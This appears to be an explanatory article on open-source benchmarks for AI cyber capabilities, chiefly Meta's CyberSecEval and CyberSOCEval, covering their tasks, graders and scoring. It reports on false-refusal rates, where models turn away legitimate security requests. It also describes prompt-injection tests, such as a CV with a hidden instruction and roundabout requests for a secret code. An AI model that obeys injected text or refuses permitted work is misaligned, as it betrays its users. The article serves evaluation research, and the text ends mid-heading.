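# Open-source benchmark suites for evaluating the cyber capabilities of AI models

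## What a cyber benchmark suite is made of

An open-source cyber benchmark suite is a published collection of tasks, test environments and graders that measures how well AI models attack and defend computer systems. AI companies, universities and government institutes use them to learn whether a model can find a flaw in a program, exploit it, repair it, or recognise a break-in from logs.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A suite is several benchmarks that one group publishes and maintains together, usually in one code repository. Usage varies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* applies "evaluation suite" to any collection of tasks that tests a particular skill or behaviour, which is closer to a single benchmark. The difference matters when someone quotes a score, because a suite has one headline score per benchmark, and a model can do well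 on one benchmark and badly on another.

### The parts of a task

In an invented example, a town library runs a small catalogue program called Shelfmark. Readers search it for books, and staff log in to a separate page. A programmer once left a working staff password in the source code. A benchmark author copies Shelfmark onto an isolated machine, fills it with made-up books and borrowers, and puts a secret string on the staff page. The model has to submit that string.

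Security trainers call this kind of exercise capture the flag (CTF), and the string is the flag. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang et al., 2026), a survey of the field, attributes the popularity of CTF tasks to their clear goal and to results that a program can verify.

The model starts with written instructions explaining where the catalogue runs, where the source code is and what a flag looks like. In older tests, it then wrote a single reply. Most newer tests use an agent, a model that works in steps, running commands and reading their output. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools, passes on the commands and enforces limits on time or spending. Anthropic distinguishes the harness that lets a model act as an agent from the one that hands out tasks, records the runs and grades them. It also points out that a test of "an agent" always tests the model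 and harness together. A better tool for searching files may therefore raise the same model's Shelfmark score.

The test environment is the set of containers or virtual machines in which the task runs. In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) also include the configuration files, the software that starts and stops the containers, and the scoring mechanism, along with the target program. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ask benchmark developers to clear leftover data between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and freeze the whole set-up on release. Clearing leftover data is easy to neglect. If one attempt at Shelfmark changes the staff password, the next attempt is a different task unless it starts from a fresh copy of the environment.

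The grader decides whether the model solved the task. Shelfmark's grader is a few lines of code that compare two strings, which would not work if the task asked for a written account of the flaw instead of a flag. Anthropic sorts graders into code, models and people. Code is fast, cheap and repeatable, but it can reject a correct answer in an unexpected form. A model can judge free text, but its verdicts vary and someone has to calibrate them against human ones. Human experts give the best judgments but are slow and expensive.

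Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a valid score. Task validity means that an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the skill being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader's result correctly shows whether the agent succeeded. Shelfmark would lack task validity if a copy of the flag lay in a folder that anyone could open. It would lack outcome validity if the grader required capital letters that the instructions never mentioned. Such flaws can distort scores greatly. On τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, Zhu and colleagues found that a dummy agent returning empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o. This happened because some requests were deliberately impossible and the grader counted an empty response to them as correct.

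One safeguard is a reference solution, a worked answer that the task writer has run through the grader. It proves that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts the solution. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that when a frontier model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is more likely to be at fault than the model.

The last component is the metric, which turns grades into a number. The simplest is the share of tasks solved. Xu and colleagues list others, including cost per success, time to first success and the fraction of milestones reached. An agent that found the Shelfmark password but ran out of time before opening the staff page would get no credit for solving the task, but some for the milestones it reached.

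### The vocabulary of flaws and attacks

The forgotten password is a known type of mistake. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a public list of such types. MITRE's *New to CWE* describes a weakness as a condition that could, in some circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. Shelfmark's weakness is listed as CWE-798, "Use of Hard-coded Credentials".

The CVE Program's *Terminology* defines a vulnerability as a flaw in an actual component that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each entry in the program's catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), has its own identifier. The US standards agency NIST explains in *Vulnerabilities* (2022) that the identifiers exist so that two parties can be sure they mean the same flaw. If Shelfmark were a real product, its password problem would get one CVE number, and hundreds of other products with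 the same mistake would get their own. Benchmark authors therefore use CWE to check that they cover enough types of flaw, and CVE to find real cases.

A proof of concept is an input that triggers a vulnerability without necessarily doing harm. Logging in to Shelfmark with the old password, seeing the staff page open and logging out again would qualify. An exploit uses the vulnerability to actually breach security, for example by reading the borrowers' records through that login. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, similarly defines an exploit as a technique for breaching a system's security in violation of its policy. A benchmark that requires only proofs of concept is less demanding than one that requires exploits, but headlines about scores often omit this difference.

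A patch is a change to the program that removes the flaw. Grading a patch takes at least two checks, one that the old password no longer works and one that staff can still log in with their own passwords. Without the second check, a version of Shelfmark that locked everyone out would pass.

MITRE ATT&CK describes attackers' behaviour, whereas CWE and CVE describe flaws. MITRE's *Get Started* calls it a knowledge base of techniques observed in the real world. A tactic is the reason for an attacker's action, a technique is how the attacker tries to achieve it, and a procedure is a specific way attackers have carried out a technique. In Shelfmark, the tactic is obtaining credentials and the technique is searching files for them. Some benchmarks use ATT&CK as a checklist of what to test, although MITRE warns users against aiming for complete coverage.

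Defenders usually work in a security operations center (SOC). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, in *Best practices for setting up a SOC*, describes a central team that collects data from across an organisation, rates threats and raises alerts, then investigates and contains incidents and helps restore systems. In a SOC version of the Shelfmark task, the model would receive a night's login records and have to identify which account the intruder used, and when.

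### Ability, willingness and safe code

Suites measure three things that are easy to confuse: what a model can do, what it agrees to do, and whether the code it writes is safe. The flag task measures ability. To measure willingness, a tester would ask the model for help breaking into a library's catalogue and judge whether the reply would be useful to an intruder. To measure safe coding, the tester would ask for an ordinary login page and scan the code for flaws such as hard-coded passwords.

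*Purple Llama CYBERSECEVAL* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2023) has separate tests for whether a model writes insecure code and whether it complies with requests for help with attacks. The first test scans the code with a fixed set of rules keyed to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), and the second uses another model to judge the replies.

What one test measures can affect the score on another. A model that refuses the flag task gets the same zero as a model that cannot do it. A model that agrees to everything may be too weak to help anyone, so Bhatt and colleagues count a reply as helpful only if it bears directly on the request and contributes significantly to it. Unusable code can look safe because it contains nothing for the scanner to flag, so they report a code-quality score beside the security score. The tests also differ in which scores are desirable. A lower rate of help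 with attacks is better for safety, but a high score on the flag task is welcome if the tester wants to use the model and worrying if the concern is misuse.

### What "open source" covers

A suite has several parts that its authors can publish or keep back, and many releases open only some of them.

The code is the harness and the graders, and it shows an outsider exactly what counts as a pass. The tasks can be withheld even when the code is public. An author could publish the Shelfmark grader and keep Shelfmark itself private, and then nobody else could reproduce a score. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) released both the code and the tasks for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Many people mean both when they call a benchmark open.

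Whether to publish reference solutions is harder to decide. They let outsiders confirm that each task works, but once public they can end up in the training data of the next model, which could then go straight to the Shelfmark password without searching for it. Run logs, the complete records of what an agent did, show whether a pass came from skill or from an accident in the set-up. Xu and colleagues want it to be standard to publish full logs, detailed enough for others to replay a run. Without logs, readers have to trust the author's account of how the agent got its score.

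A suite also has a licence. Code on a public site still belongs to its author, and without a licence others have no general right to copy, change or redistribute it. A suite can also contain other people's software or old competition puzzles that have their own terms. MITRE's terms for CWE are permissive and let any organisation use the list free of charge for research or commercial purposes.

### Pass@k

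A model that fails Shelfmark on one run may solve it on the next, because its output varies. Pass@k accounts for this by measuring the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Chen and colleagues adopted the metric from Kulal and colleagues and developed a better way to estimate it. Raising k from 1 to 100 increased the share of HumanEval problems that their model Codex solved from 28.8% to 70.2%.

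The obvious method is to make k attempts at each task and note whether any succeeded, but the answer then jumps about from one run of the benchmark to the next. Chen and colleagues instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the successes, c, and calculate for each task

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

before averaging over all tasks. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The lower term counts every possible group of k attempts out of the n. The upper term counts the groups that contain nothing but failures. Their ratio is the chance that a randomly chosen group fails entirely, and one minus that is the chance of at least one success.

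Suppose a model tries Shelfmark four times and finds the flag once, so that n = 4 and c = 1.

| k | Groups of k attempts | Groups with only failures | pass@k | Shortcut: 1 − (1 − c/n)^k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The last column treats the observed success rate, one in four, as the true rate. Chen and colleagues show that this shortcut gives estimates that are too low on average for any k above 1.

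*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) states two assumptions behind the estimator: the attempts are independent, and n is reasonably large compared with k. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts for values of k up to 100. The Shelfmark result comes from only four attempts, and its perfect pass@4 in the table means only that the model succeeded once. A model with a true success rate of 10% has a 29% chance of scoring exactly one success in four, and a model with a true rate of 50% has a 25% chance, so the result barely distinguishes the two.

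Pass@k also assumes that somebody can recognise the successful attempt. Chen and colleagues compare it to choosing the best of k answers using an oracle that knows the tests. This is fairly realistic for break-ins, because an intruder can see that the staff page has opened. A defender with ten candidate patches has no such signal, so pass@1 is less misleading for patching. Anthropic describes a stricter metric, pass^k, which is the probability that all k attempts succeed. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 42% chance of succeeding in all three.

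### From single answers to real software, 2023 to 2026

The first wave of cyber tests, in 2023, mostly required one reply per question, either a choice among given answers about security knowledge or the completion of a piece of code. Knowledge tests are still being published, such as *CyberCertBench* (2026), which draws on professional certifications. Agents also attempted CTF challenges in a 2023 test that *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) cites, but the larger CTF sets followed in 2024. After that, new benchmarks increasingly used vulnerabilities from real software. The sizes below come from Bhatt and colleagues for the first row, Abdelnabi and colleagues for CyberGym, and Xu and colleagues for the rest.

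| Year | Benchmark or suite | Tasks | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | CyberSecEval | Code completion; requests for help with attacks | 1,000 attack requests, plus coding prompts |
| 2024 | NYU CTF Bench | CTF challenges | 200 |
| 2024 | Cybench | Professional-level CTF challenges | 40 |
| 2024 | 3CB | Challenges arranged by ATT&CK | 15 |
| 2025 | CVE-Bench | Attacks on web applications with severe CVEs | 40 |
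| 2025 | ExCyTIn-Bench | Questions about logs of simulated attacks | 589 |
| 2025 | CyberGym | Reproducing vulnerabilities in real software | 1,507 |

The number of tasks in a suite is a poor guide to its difficulty, since a question about a log and a break-in that takes a professional hours each count as one task. Defence has consistently had less attention than attack. Xu and colleagues' 2026 compendium lists seven benchmarks for attack, two for defence and two that cover both.

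## CyberSecEval, a suite that grew by versions

CyberSecEval is Meta's suite of cyber tests for language models and is part of Purple Llama, the company's collection of open safety tools. Version 1 came out in December 2023 and tested whether models write insecure code and whether they help with attacks. Version 2 followed in April 2024, version 3 in July 2024 and version 4 in 2025. Each kept the older tests and added new ones, so the current suite contains both single-reply tests from 2023 and tests of agents.

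Meta's *Introducing Purple Llama for Safe and Responsible AI Development* (2023) presented the first version as a way to address risks listed in AI companies' commitments to the White House. Bhatt and colleagues were also responding to the large amount of code that programmers were already accepting from AI assistants. Programmers accepted 22% of the suggestions in one large deployment at Meta, and an earlier study with hand-written tests had found 40% of AI assistants' code suggestions vulnerable.

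### Insecure code

The insecure-code test draws on insecure practices in real open-source code. A pattern-based scanner, the Insecure Code Detector, finds them using 189 rules that cover 50 CWE types in eight programming languages, and each match becomes a test. In the autocomplete variant, the model receives the ten lines before the insecure one and continues from there. In the instruct variant, another model turns the surrounding code into a plain-language request, and the tested model writes a program to fulfill it. The scanner then applies the same rules to the tested model's code, and the score is the share of replies in which it finds no insecure practices.

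Across seven models from the Llama 2, Code Llama and GPT families, Bhatt and colleagues found insecure code in 30% of version 1 test cases on average. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reported rates that were no lower. Llama 3 405B wrote insecure code in 31% of autocomplete tests and 39% of instruct tests, compared with 30% and 35% for GPT-4 Turbo. Every test comes from a place where someone had already written insecure code, so these rates don't apply to everyday programming.

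The scanner also makes mistakes. Bhatt and colleagues labelled 50 replies per language by hand and found that 96% of the replies it flagged were insecure (its precision) and that it flagged 79% of the insecure replies (its recall). If those rates hold for the whole test, a reported rate of 30% insecure replies should be corrected to 30% × 0.96 / 0.79, or about 36%. The same scanner selects the tests, so the benchmark omits any insecure practice that its rules don't describe, and the scanner misses that practice if a model writes it.

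Bhatt and colleagues found that models with better coding skills wrote more insecure code, and speculated that these models had learned more of the bad habits in their training data. Part of this pattern comes from measuring skill with BLEU, a text-similarity score, which they used to compare each reply with the original code. Since the original contains the insecure practice, a model that reproduces it gets a higher skill score for writing insecure code. However, Wan and colleagues also found more insecure code from larger Llama 3 models, in a comparison that does not depend on BLEU.

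In *Rethinking CyberSecEval*, Hariharan, Majid and colleagues call the suite a useful contribution but find its main drawbacks in this test. Bhatt and colleagues had acknowledged from the start that static patterns produce false alarms and misses, but argued that the scanner was accurate enough to show a model's general tendency over hundreds of cases. Meta has since corrected the data and the arithmetic. According to Exceeds AI, which summarises developers' commits, one contributor removed invalid prompts from the instruct set in August 2025 and in October fixed an error in the insecure-code rate that arose when several models ran together. Exceeds AI does not link either change to the critique. Scores from before and after the changes may not be comparable.

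Wan and colleagues recommend Code Shield, a filter that blocks insecure suggestions before they reach the programmer. Code Shield uses the same scanner as the benchmark, so a model whose output it filters is almost certain to do well on this test.

### Attack requests and false refusals

The compliance test measures how often a model helps when someone asks for an attack. Security engineers wrote three kinds of sentence fragments: openings such as "As a security tester", forms of request, and techniques from MITRE ATT&CK. Bhatt and colleagues combined the fragments into full requests and had Llama-70b-chat rewrite them to add variety. This produced 100 prompts for each of ten ATT&CK categories.

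The tested model answers each prompt in text or code, three times in the original study. A pattern matcher first looks for refusals. If it finds none, one model explains what the reply would mean for an attack, and a second model, the judge, decides whether the reply would help an attacker. The compliance rate is the share of all replies that the judge labels malicious. In version 1 it averaged 52%. Models refused most often when the request concerned hiding on a compromised system or running an attacker's code there. They helped more often with requests to survey a network, which administrators also do.

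Bhatt and colleagues checked this procedure against 465 hand-inspected replies and found 94% precision and 84% recall. Those figures apply to the two models they used, Llama-70b-chat and CodeLlama-13b. Meta's *MITRE and FRR Benchmarks*, the instructions for running the test, recommends GPT-3.5 for both jobs. Two teams that pick different judges can therefore get different compliance rates for the same model, and neither can assume that the published accuracy applies to its results.

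*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (Young and Moody, 2026) reviews 13 public sets of malicious-code prompts, counting the CyberSecEval family as one, and finds that none reports a statistic such as Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several raters agree beyond chance. The check on 465 replies compares the judge with human labels but doesn't measure how often two people would agree with each other. This gap matters because Bhatt and colleagues themselves call helpfulness to attackers "subjective and complex". Young and Moody also warn against comparing refusal rates across prompt sets, since the sets differ in their requests and in how answers are labeled.

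Another weakness of version 1 was that a developer could get a perfect compliance score by making the model refuse everything that sounded like security. *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024) therefore added a set of borderline prompts, which look suspicious but are legitimate, many of them about defence. The set now has 750 prompts. A keyword check searches each of the model's answers for the wording of a refusal, and the false refusal rate is the share of these prompts that the model refuses.

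Suppose a company is choosing between two invented models.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack requests it helped with | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 200 of 1,000 (20%) |
| Legitimate requests it refused | 450 of 750 (60%) | 30 of 750 (4%) |

Choosing between the models requires both their compliance rates and their false refusal rates, along with some idea of how common attack requests are. Model A looks twice as safe on compliance alone. Suppose that the company's users send 10,000 requests like these, of which 100 are attacks and 9,900 are legitimate. Model A helps with 10 attacks and refuses 5,940 legitimate requests, while Model B helps with 20 attacks and refuses 396 legitimate requests. Choosing Model A would prevent ten harmful replies but add 5,544 refusals of legitimate requests. That may be worthwhile if each harmful reply could do great damage, but it isn't if a web search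 would provide the same help.

When Bhatt and colleagues repeated the compliance test for version 2, the average compliance rate had fallen from 52% to 28%, which they took as a sign that the industry was paying more attention. The two averages cover different sets of models, however, so the drop does not measure change in the same models. CodeLlama-70B stood out for its improvement, refusing attack requests about as often as the best models. It also refused 70% of the borderline prompts, while several other models stayed below 15%.

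Filters outside the model raise the same problem. Wan and colleagues screened the inputs and outputs of Llama 3 405B with Llama Guard 3, a model that detects harmful content. Compliance with attack requests fell by about half, but the false refusal rate rose from almost zero to 10%. When Llama Guard screened only the outputs, the false refusal rate was 2%.

The two rates can be misleading even when read together. A model that answers every question with nonsense scores perfectly on both tests, because it gives attackers no useful help and never refuses. The keyword check detects only refusals and does not assess the quality of the answer.

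### Prompt injection and code interpreters

Prompt injection is an attack on the application built around a model. The attacker places instructions in text the model reads, hoping it will follow them instead of the developer's. The day after Purple Llama's launch, Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, complained that the project's material mentioned the problem only once and described it wrongly (Willison, 2023). Version 2 added tests for it four months later.

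Each test has a system prompt containing a rule, an input designed to get around the rule, and a question for a judge model. If Shelfmark's library added a chat assistant and told it never to reveal the code for the staff door, the input might ask for the code in a roundabout way, and the judge would answer whether the reply contained it. This is easier than judging helpfulness to attackers, because the question has a definite answer. Some inputs come directly from the user, while indirect ones sit inside a document that the user asks the model to process, such as a CV with a hidden instruction to praise the candidate. The tests also separate breaches with an obvious harm, such as a leaked password, from inputs that only draw the model off its assigned topic.

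The set covers 15 techniques and leaves out attacks that adapt over several turns. Asking for the forbidden content in another format worked in most cases, but disguising the request in a code such as Morse rarely worked.

The headline success rate differs from passage to passage. Bhatt and colleagues give 26% to 41% across models in their abstract, averages of 17.1% and above in the results, and 13% to 47% in the conclusion. They report the same 13% to 47% range for code-interpreter abuse, so its use in the conclusion may be a slip. The abstract on Meta's site, *CYBERSECEVAL 2* (2024), gives 25% to 50%. By all these figures, every tested model failed a substantial share of the tests, but anyone who quotes a figure should say which passage it comes from. Version 3 added injections hidden in images, although Wan and colleagues did not run those tests in their paper.

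Some models can run the code they write, usually in an isolated environment. The code-interpreter test measures whether a model is willing to help when a user asks it to attack that environment or use it to attack others. The test has 500 requests in five categories, including breaking out of the container, gaining higher privileges and sending scam messages. A judge model reads the code that the tested model returns and decides whether that model complied. The harness never runs the code, which keeps the test inexpensive, portable and safe. A reply therefore counts as compliance even if its code would have failed.

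In version 2, models complied with 35% of these requests on average. Wan and colleagues later reported about 1% for Llama 3 405B and 0.8% for GPT-4 Turbo. The two papers tested different models, which may explain part of the gap. In both papers, Meta's researchers treat refusal as a second line of defence behind a properly isolated environment.

### Exploitation, phishing and autonomous attacks

The exploitation tests, also from version 2, measure ability. A generator writes programs of about 100 lines, each containing a flaw, along with an input known to trigger it. The model reads the program and returns its own input. In most cases, the program then runs on that input and prints a score. Some tests give partial credit, for example half a point for overwriting a value in memory and a full point for changing it to the required one. Most of the programs are randomly generated, so a model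 cannot have memorised their answers. The insecure-code test lacks this protection because it draws on public code, although Bhatt and colleagues label each case with its source so that developers can exclude it from training.

No model did well in 2024. Most scored zero on simple memory overflows and on attacks against databases, where GPT-4 scored 20%. Bhatt and colleagues concluded that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack or defence, but this conclusion applied to models answering in a single reply. Google's researchers then built an agent harness called Naptime, which Wan and colleagues acknowledge produced results up to 20 times better on the same tests. Wan and colleagues left agents for this test to future work and again used plain prompts in version 3, so the 2024 scores are a lower bound on what those models could do.

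Version 3 turned to possible harm to third parties. In its spear-phishing test, the tested model writes messages to trick a particular person into doing something, such as opening an attachment. Another model first invents a victim with a job, interests and a home region, and a model then plays that victim in conversation with the tested model. A judge model rates the result. Wan and colleagues ran 250 cases per model and had four people rate a sample of ten cases on a five-point scale without knowing which model had written the messages. Their ratings averaged 2.90 for GPT-4 Turbo, 2.62 for Llama 3 405B and 1.53 for Mixtral 8x22B, where 3 means intermediate skill.

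The judge's scores correlated strongly with the human ones (r = 0.89), which shows that the judge ranked dialogues much as people did. The correlation would be just as high if the judge had rated every dialogue a full point too generously. The simulated victims may also be more or less gullible than real ones, which Wan and colleagues list as a limitation.

The phishing test used a version of Llama 3 without safety training, because refusals would otherwise have lowered its score. This is the cleanest way to measure a model's ability separately from its tendency to refuse, but usually only the model's developer can do it. An outsider who runs the test on a released model measures a mixture of the two.

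In the autonomous-operations test, an agent starts on one machine with ordinary attack tools and a short list of leaked passwords, and its target is a Windows server on an isolated network. For 100 rounds, the model returns commands, and the harness runs them and passes back the output. Judge models then compare the transcript with a list of goals based on what ransomware groups do, from gaining access to covering tracks. Across 85 runs, all four models tested could survey the network, but none achieved a goal that Wan and colleagues rated high-risk. The runs used no advanced prompting, so a determined attacker might have got further.

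This test's grading is the least reliable in the suite. Wan and colleagues report that a judge produced false positives, crediting agents with things they had not done. They describe the final scores as a consensus of three judges, but elsewhere in the paper they list a consensus of judges as future work. They also propose using more human raters and properly measuring how often raters agree, which is close to what Young and Moody asked for two years later. Inspecting the target machine after each run would be a more reliable check than reading the transcript.

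Wan and colleagues also ran an experiment with 62 Meta employees, half of them experts in attacking systems. Participants spent an hour on one hacking challenge with a search engine, then an hour on another with both a search engine and Llama 3 405B. Novices completed 39 phases with the model and 32 without it, while experts completed 6% fewer with it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants always used the model in the second hour, so practice and tiredness could have affected both results. Meta released the automated tests, but a repository can't include an experiment with human participants, and this one remains a one-off measurement of a 2024 model.

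### Version 4 and the repository today

Versions 1 to 3 mostly measured risks. Meta's *Llama Protections* describes version 4 as an extension to defence. The new version adds AutoPatchBench, which covers repairing flaws, and CyberSOCEval, which covers the work of a security operations centre (SOC) and was developed by Meta with the security company CrowdStrike. Meta says it wants version 4 to encourage developers to build capable defensive tools.

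Version 4 was still the latest in Meta's documentation in May 2026. The repository has had little recent activity. A March 2026 copy of Meta's GitHub page shows the last update on 18 March, with 23 open issues and 22 open pull requests. Exceeds AI, which covers only one contributor, lists new tests in September 2025 and only dependency maintenance in January and February 2026. Meta had still not archived the repository in June 2026, though it had archived its official repositories for Llama 3 and Code Llama.

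### Why an average over the suite means nothing

The figures from the eight older groups of tests point in different directions.

| Test | Version | What it measures | What a higher figure means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code (pass rate) | 1 | Safety of ordinary code | Fewer insecure practices |
| Attack requests | 1 | Willingness, partly ability | More help for attackers |
| False refusals | 2 | Excess caution | More legitimate users turned away |
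| Prompt injection | 2 | Resistance to manipulation | More successful attacks on the model |
| Interpreter abuse | 2 | Willingness | More compliance |
| Exploitation | 2 | Ability | More skill |
| Spear phishing | 3 | Ability | More persuasive deception |
| Autonomous operations | 3 | Ability | More goals reached |

Reversing some of the scales does not solve the problem. If the six tests from versions 1 and 2 were all converted so that 100 is the best score, with skill at exploitation counted as good, a model that refuses every request would average 67. It would get 100 for insecure code, since the scanner would have nothing to flag, 100 each for attack requests, injection and interpreter abuse, and zero for both false refusals and exploitation. A useful model could get the same average by scoring 70 for insecure code, 75 for attack requests, 70 for injection, 75 for interpreter abuse, 95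 for false refusals and 15 for exploitation.

Counting skill at exploitation as good was a choice, and a team worried about misuse would count it as bad and get a different average from the same results. Inspect Evals' *CyberSecEval 4*, an adaptation of the suite, states that averages across its tasks "are not meaningful". People still publish single scores. For example, in June 2026 LLM Stats' *CyberSecEval 4*, a page on a site that collects benchmark results, gave Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 a "CyberSecEval 4 score" of 0.630 and cited the version 3 paper for the method.

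## Tests of security operations work

CyberSOCEval, the security operations part of Meta's suite, tests two everyday analyst tasks: reading records of what a suspicious program did and reading reports on how attackers work. Other groups have also built defensive benchmarks, and these differ mostly in how much of the analyst's work the model must do. Quizzes test only recall of facts, while CyberSOCEval provides the evidence along with each question. In an investigation, the model is given a question and must find the evidence itself, and in a threat hunt it is given only the logs.

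### Knowledge quizzes

Quizzes such as CyberCertBench are simple to run, since the harness only sends a question and compares the reply with a stored answer. *CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) describes several earlier quizzes. The CyberMetric paper compares dozens of models on thousands of multiple-choice questions generated from standards documents and the CWE list. SEvenLLM has 1,300 questions on threat intelligence, in English and Chinese.

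CTIBench tests both recall and judgment. The model answers multiple-choice questions about threats, matches vulnerabilities to their underlying causes, predicts the severity of vulnerabilities on a standard scale, and names the group behind an attack from a description of it.

A quiz on Shelfmark, the invented library catalogue, might test whether a model can name the CWE entry for a password left in the source code. An analyst can look that up in seconds, and a model can answer correctly but still fail to find the intruder's login in a night of logs. Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025) found that existing benchmarks mostly measured memorised knowledge, so they built *ExCyTIn-Bench*, an interactive test. Quizzes are probably most useful for ruling models out, because a model that can't explain what ransomware is will do poorly at analysing logs.

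### How CyberSOCEval's authors built the questions

Meta and CrowdStrike released CyberSOCEval in September 2025, partly because the tests used in earlier studies of AI in security operations centers were not public. It has 609 questions on malware and 588 on threat intelligence.

For the malware questions, Deason and colleagues picked public samples of malicious Windows programs based on how common they were. The samples include ransomware, programs that steal passwords, a family of remote-control programs, and two kinds that evade or disable security software. The team ran each sample in a sandbox, an isolated machine that records what a program does. The sandbox's report lists the processes the program started, the files it left behind and any known malicious patterns it matched.

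Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, prompted to act as a SOC expert with more than 15 years of experience, then wrote hard interview questions about each report, drawing on eight topics. A model checked each question and its answers, and the software discarded invalid questions and tried again. Security experts reviewed every remaining question and edited it where necessary.

The threat-intelligence questions come from 45 reports that CrowdStrike and US government bodies published on attackers and their methods. Two Llama models wrote most of the questions, using two methods. In the first, the model received a category, such as a stage of an attack, and wrote a question about it. In the second, it extracted chains of relationships from the report, such as a group using a program that exploits a vulnerability, and then wrote questions that required following several links. The instructions for checking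 questions were to reject any whose answer appeared directly in the report. Deason and colleagues also wrote a few questions by hand that depend entirely on a picture.

The tested model sees the threat reports as page images and the sandbox reports as text. The sandbox reports are so long that the malware prompts run to 128,000 tokens (word fragments), or about 32,000 in shortened form. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) used only the threat-intelligence half because its models had trained on at most 8,000 tokens at a time. Shortening the reports seems to do little harm, since Deason and colleagues found no statistically significant difference for any model between full reports and versions cut down to the main fields.

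### Exact match and Jaccard similarity

A question can have several correct options. The main score uses exact match, which gives the model credit only if it chooses all the correct options and no others. Deason and colleagues also report Jaccard similarity, which gives partial credit. It is the number of options in both the model's answer and the correct answer, divided by the number in either one.

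Suppose someone sends Shelfmark's library a malicious program disguised as a catalogue update. A question lists nine things the program might have done, labelled A to I, and the correct options are A, C and F.

| Model's answer | Options shared | Options in either | Jaccard | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, C, F | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 1 |
| A, C | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 0 |
| A, C, F, H | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |
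| All nine | 3 | 9 | 0.33 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 0.00 | 0 |

Over these five answers, the average is 55% by Jaccard and 20% by exact match. A model that usually adds one wrong option would score close to zero under exact match, even though an analyst might find its answers useful. An exact-match score of 30% therefore does not mean that the model misread 70% of what the malware did. Jaccard can be too generous, since it gives a third of a point for selecting every option.

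Exact match also makes guessing much less profitable. In their appendices, Deason and colleagues imagine a guesser who first picks at random how many options to choose, from one to nine, and then picks that many at random. If a malware question has K correct options, the chance of a perfect answer is

1 / (9 × C(9, K))

where C(9, K) is the number of ways to choose K options from nine. For the library question, with K = 3, this is 1 in 756. For a question with one correct option it is 1 in 81. About 39% of the malware questions have a single correct option, 23% have two and 17% have three, and averaging over the whole set gives 0.63%. The same calculation with six options gives 1.7% for threat intelligence.

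Always guessing the same number of options would do better. Deason and colleagues calculate that always choosing one option would score 4.3% on the malware questions, and that always choosing two, the most common number of correct options, would score 2.9% on the threat intelligence questions. Always choosing one would score higher on threat intelligence, at 5.7%, because 201 of the 588 questions have a single correct option and one guess in six would hit it. All of these figures are far below the models' scores, so the choice of guessing strategy hardly matters here. The same model's score without the report would be a tougher baseline, since the wording of a question can give away part of the answer.

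### What models scored in 2025

Models answered between 23% and 34% of the malware questions correctly. The first published results were lower because of a bug in the benchmark's code, which a security team at Microsoft found. Deason and colleagues corrected the figures in October 2025, but the old ones still circulate. For example, *LLMs in the SOC (Part 1)*, a commentary on such benchmarks by the security company SentinelOne, gives a range from the teens to the high 20s.

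On threat intelligence questions, models scored between 43% and 53% when given the reports as page images, and 5 to 10 percentage points higher when given the text instead. Adding the images to the text did not raise scores further and sometimes lowered them slightly. One of the handwritten questions depends on a screenshot in a report. All six models answered it correctly from the images, but only OpenAI's o3 did so from the text, and three did when given both. Deason and colleagues suspect that models rely too heavily on text when both are available.

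Larger and newer models generally did better. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did not have the large advantage they have in mathematics and coding. Deason and colleagues suggest that developers had not trained them to reason about security. But the study compares different models, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of reasoning.

All these scores are out of date, because the research was complete before GPT-5 and Claude 4 came out, and several generations of models have followed. The benchmark has 609 questions, so a score of 30% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.6 points in each direction. That is small enough to separate the best model from the worst, but often too large to separate models ranked next to each other.

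Deason and colleagues list several limits themselves:

- They chose multiple choice because it is repeatable and easy to interpret, and accept that it is less realistic than free-form answers or deciding when to act. SentinelOne makes the same complaint, that the format turns complex workflows into simplified questions.
- The malware logs come only from Windows machines. Deason and colleagues argue that much of what they test carries over to attacks that use no malicious file, because both leave similar traces, but they have not tested this.
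- Llama models wrote the questions, which may favour Llama models in the results. Other companies' terms of use ruled out using their models for this. Expert editing should reduce the bias, but nobody has measured how much of it remains.
- An organisation's own logs and threats may look quite different, so the scores are better for comparing models than for predicting how often a model will be right at work.

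The software that reads the answers can also introduce errors. Deason and colleagues adjusted the instructions for individual models when many of their replies did not fit the expected format. Ignoring such mismatches can distort results much more than giving models different instructions. *When the Ruler is Broken* (2026) reports that a small model scored 0% at identifying threats in 50 security-log examples under a strict parser, but the same replies scored 76% under a parser that tolerated variations in format. Claude Sonnet scored 88% under the tolerant parser, so the true gap between the two models was 12 points, not the 88 that the strict parser would have shown.

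### Investigations that start from a question

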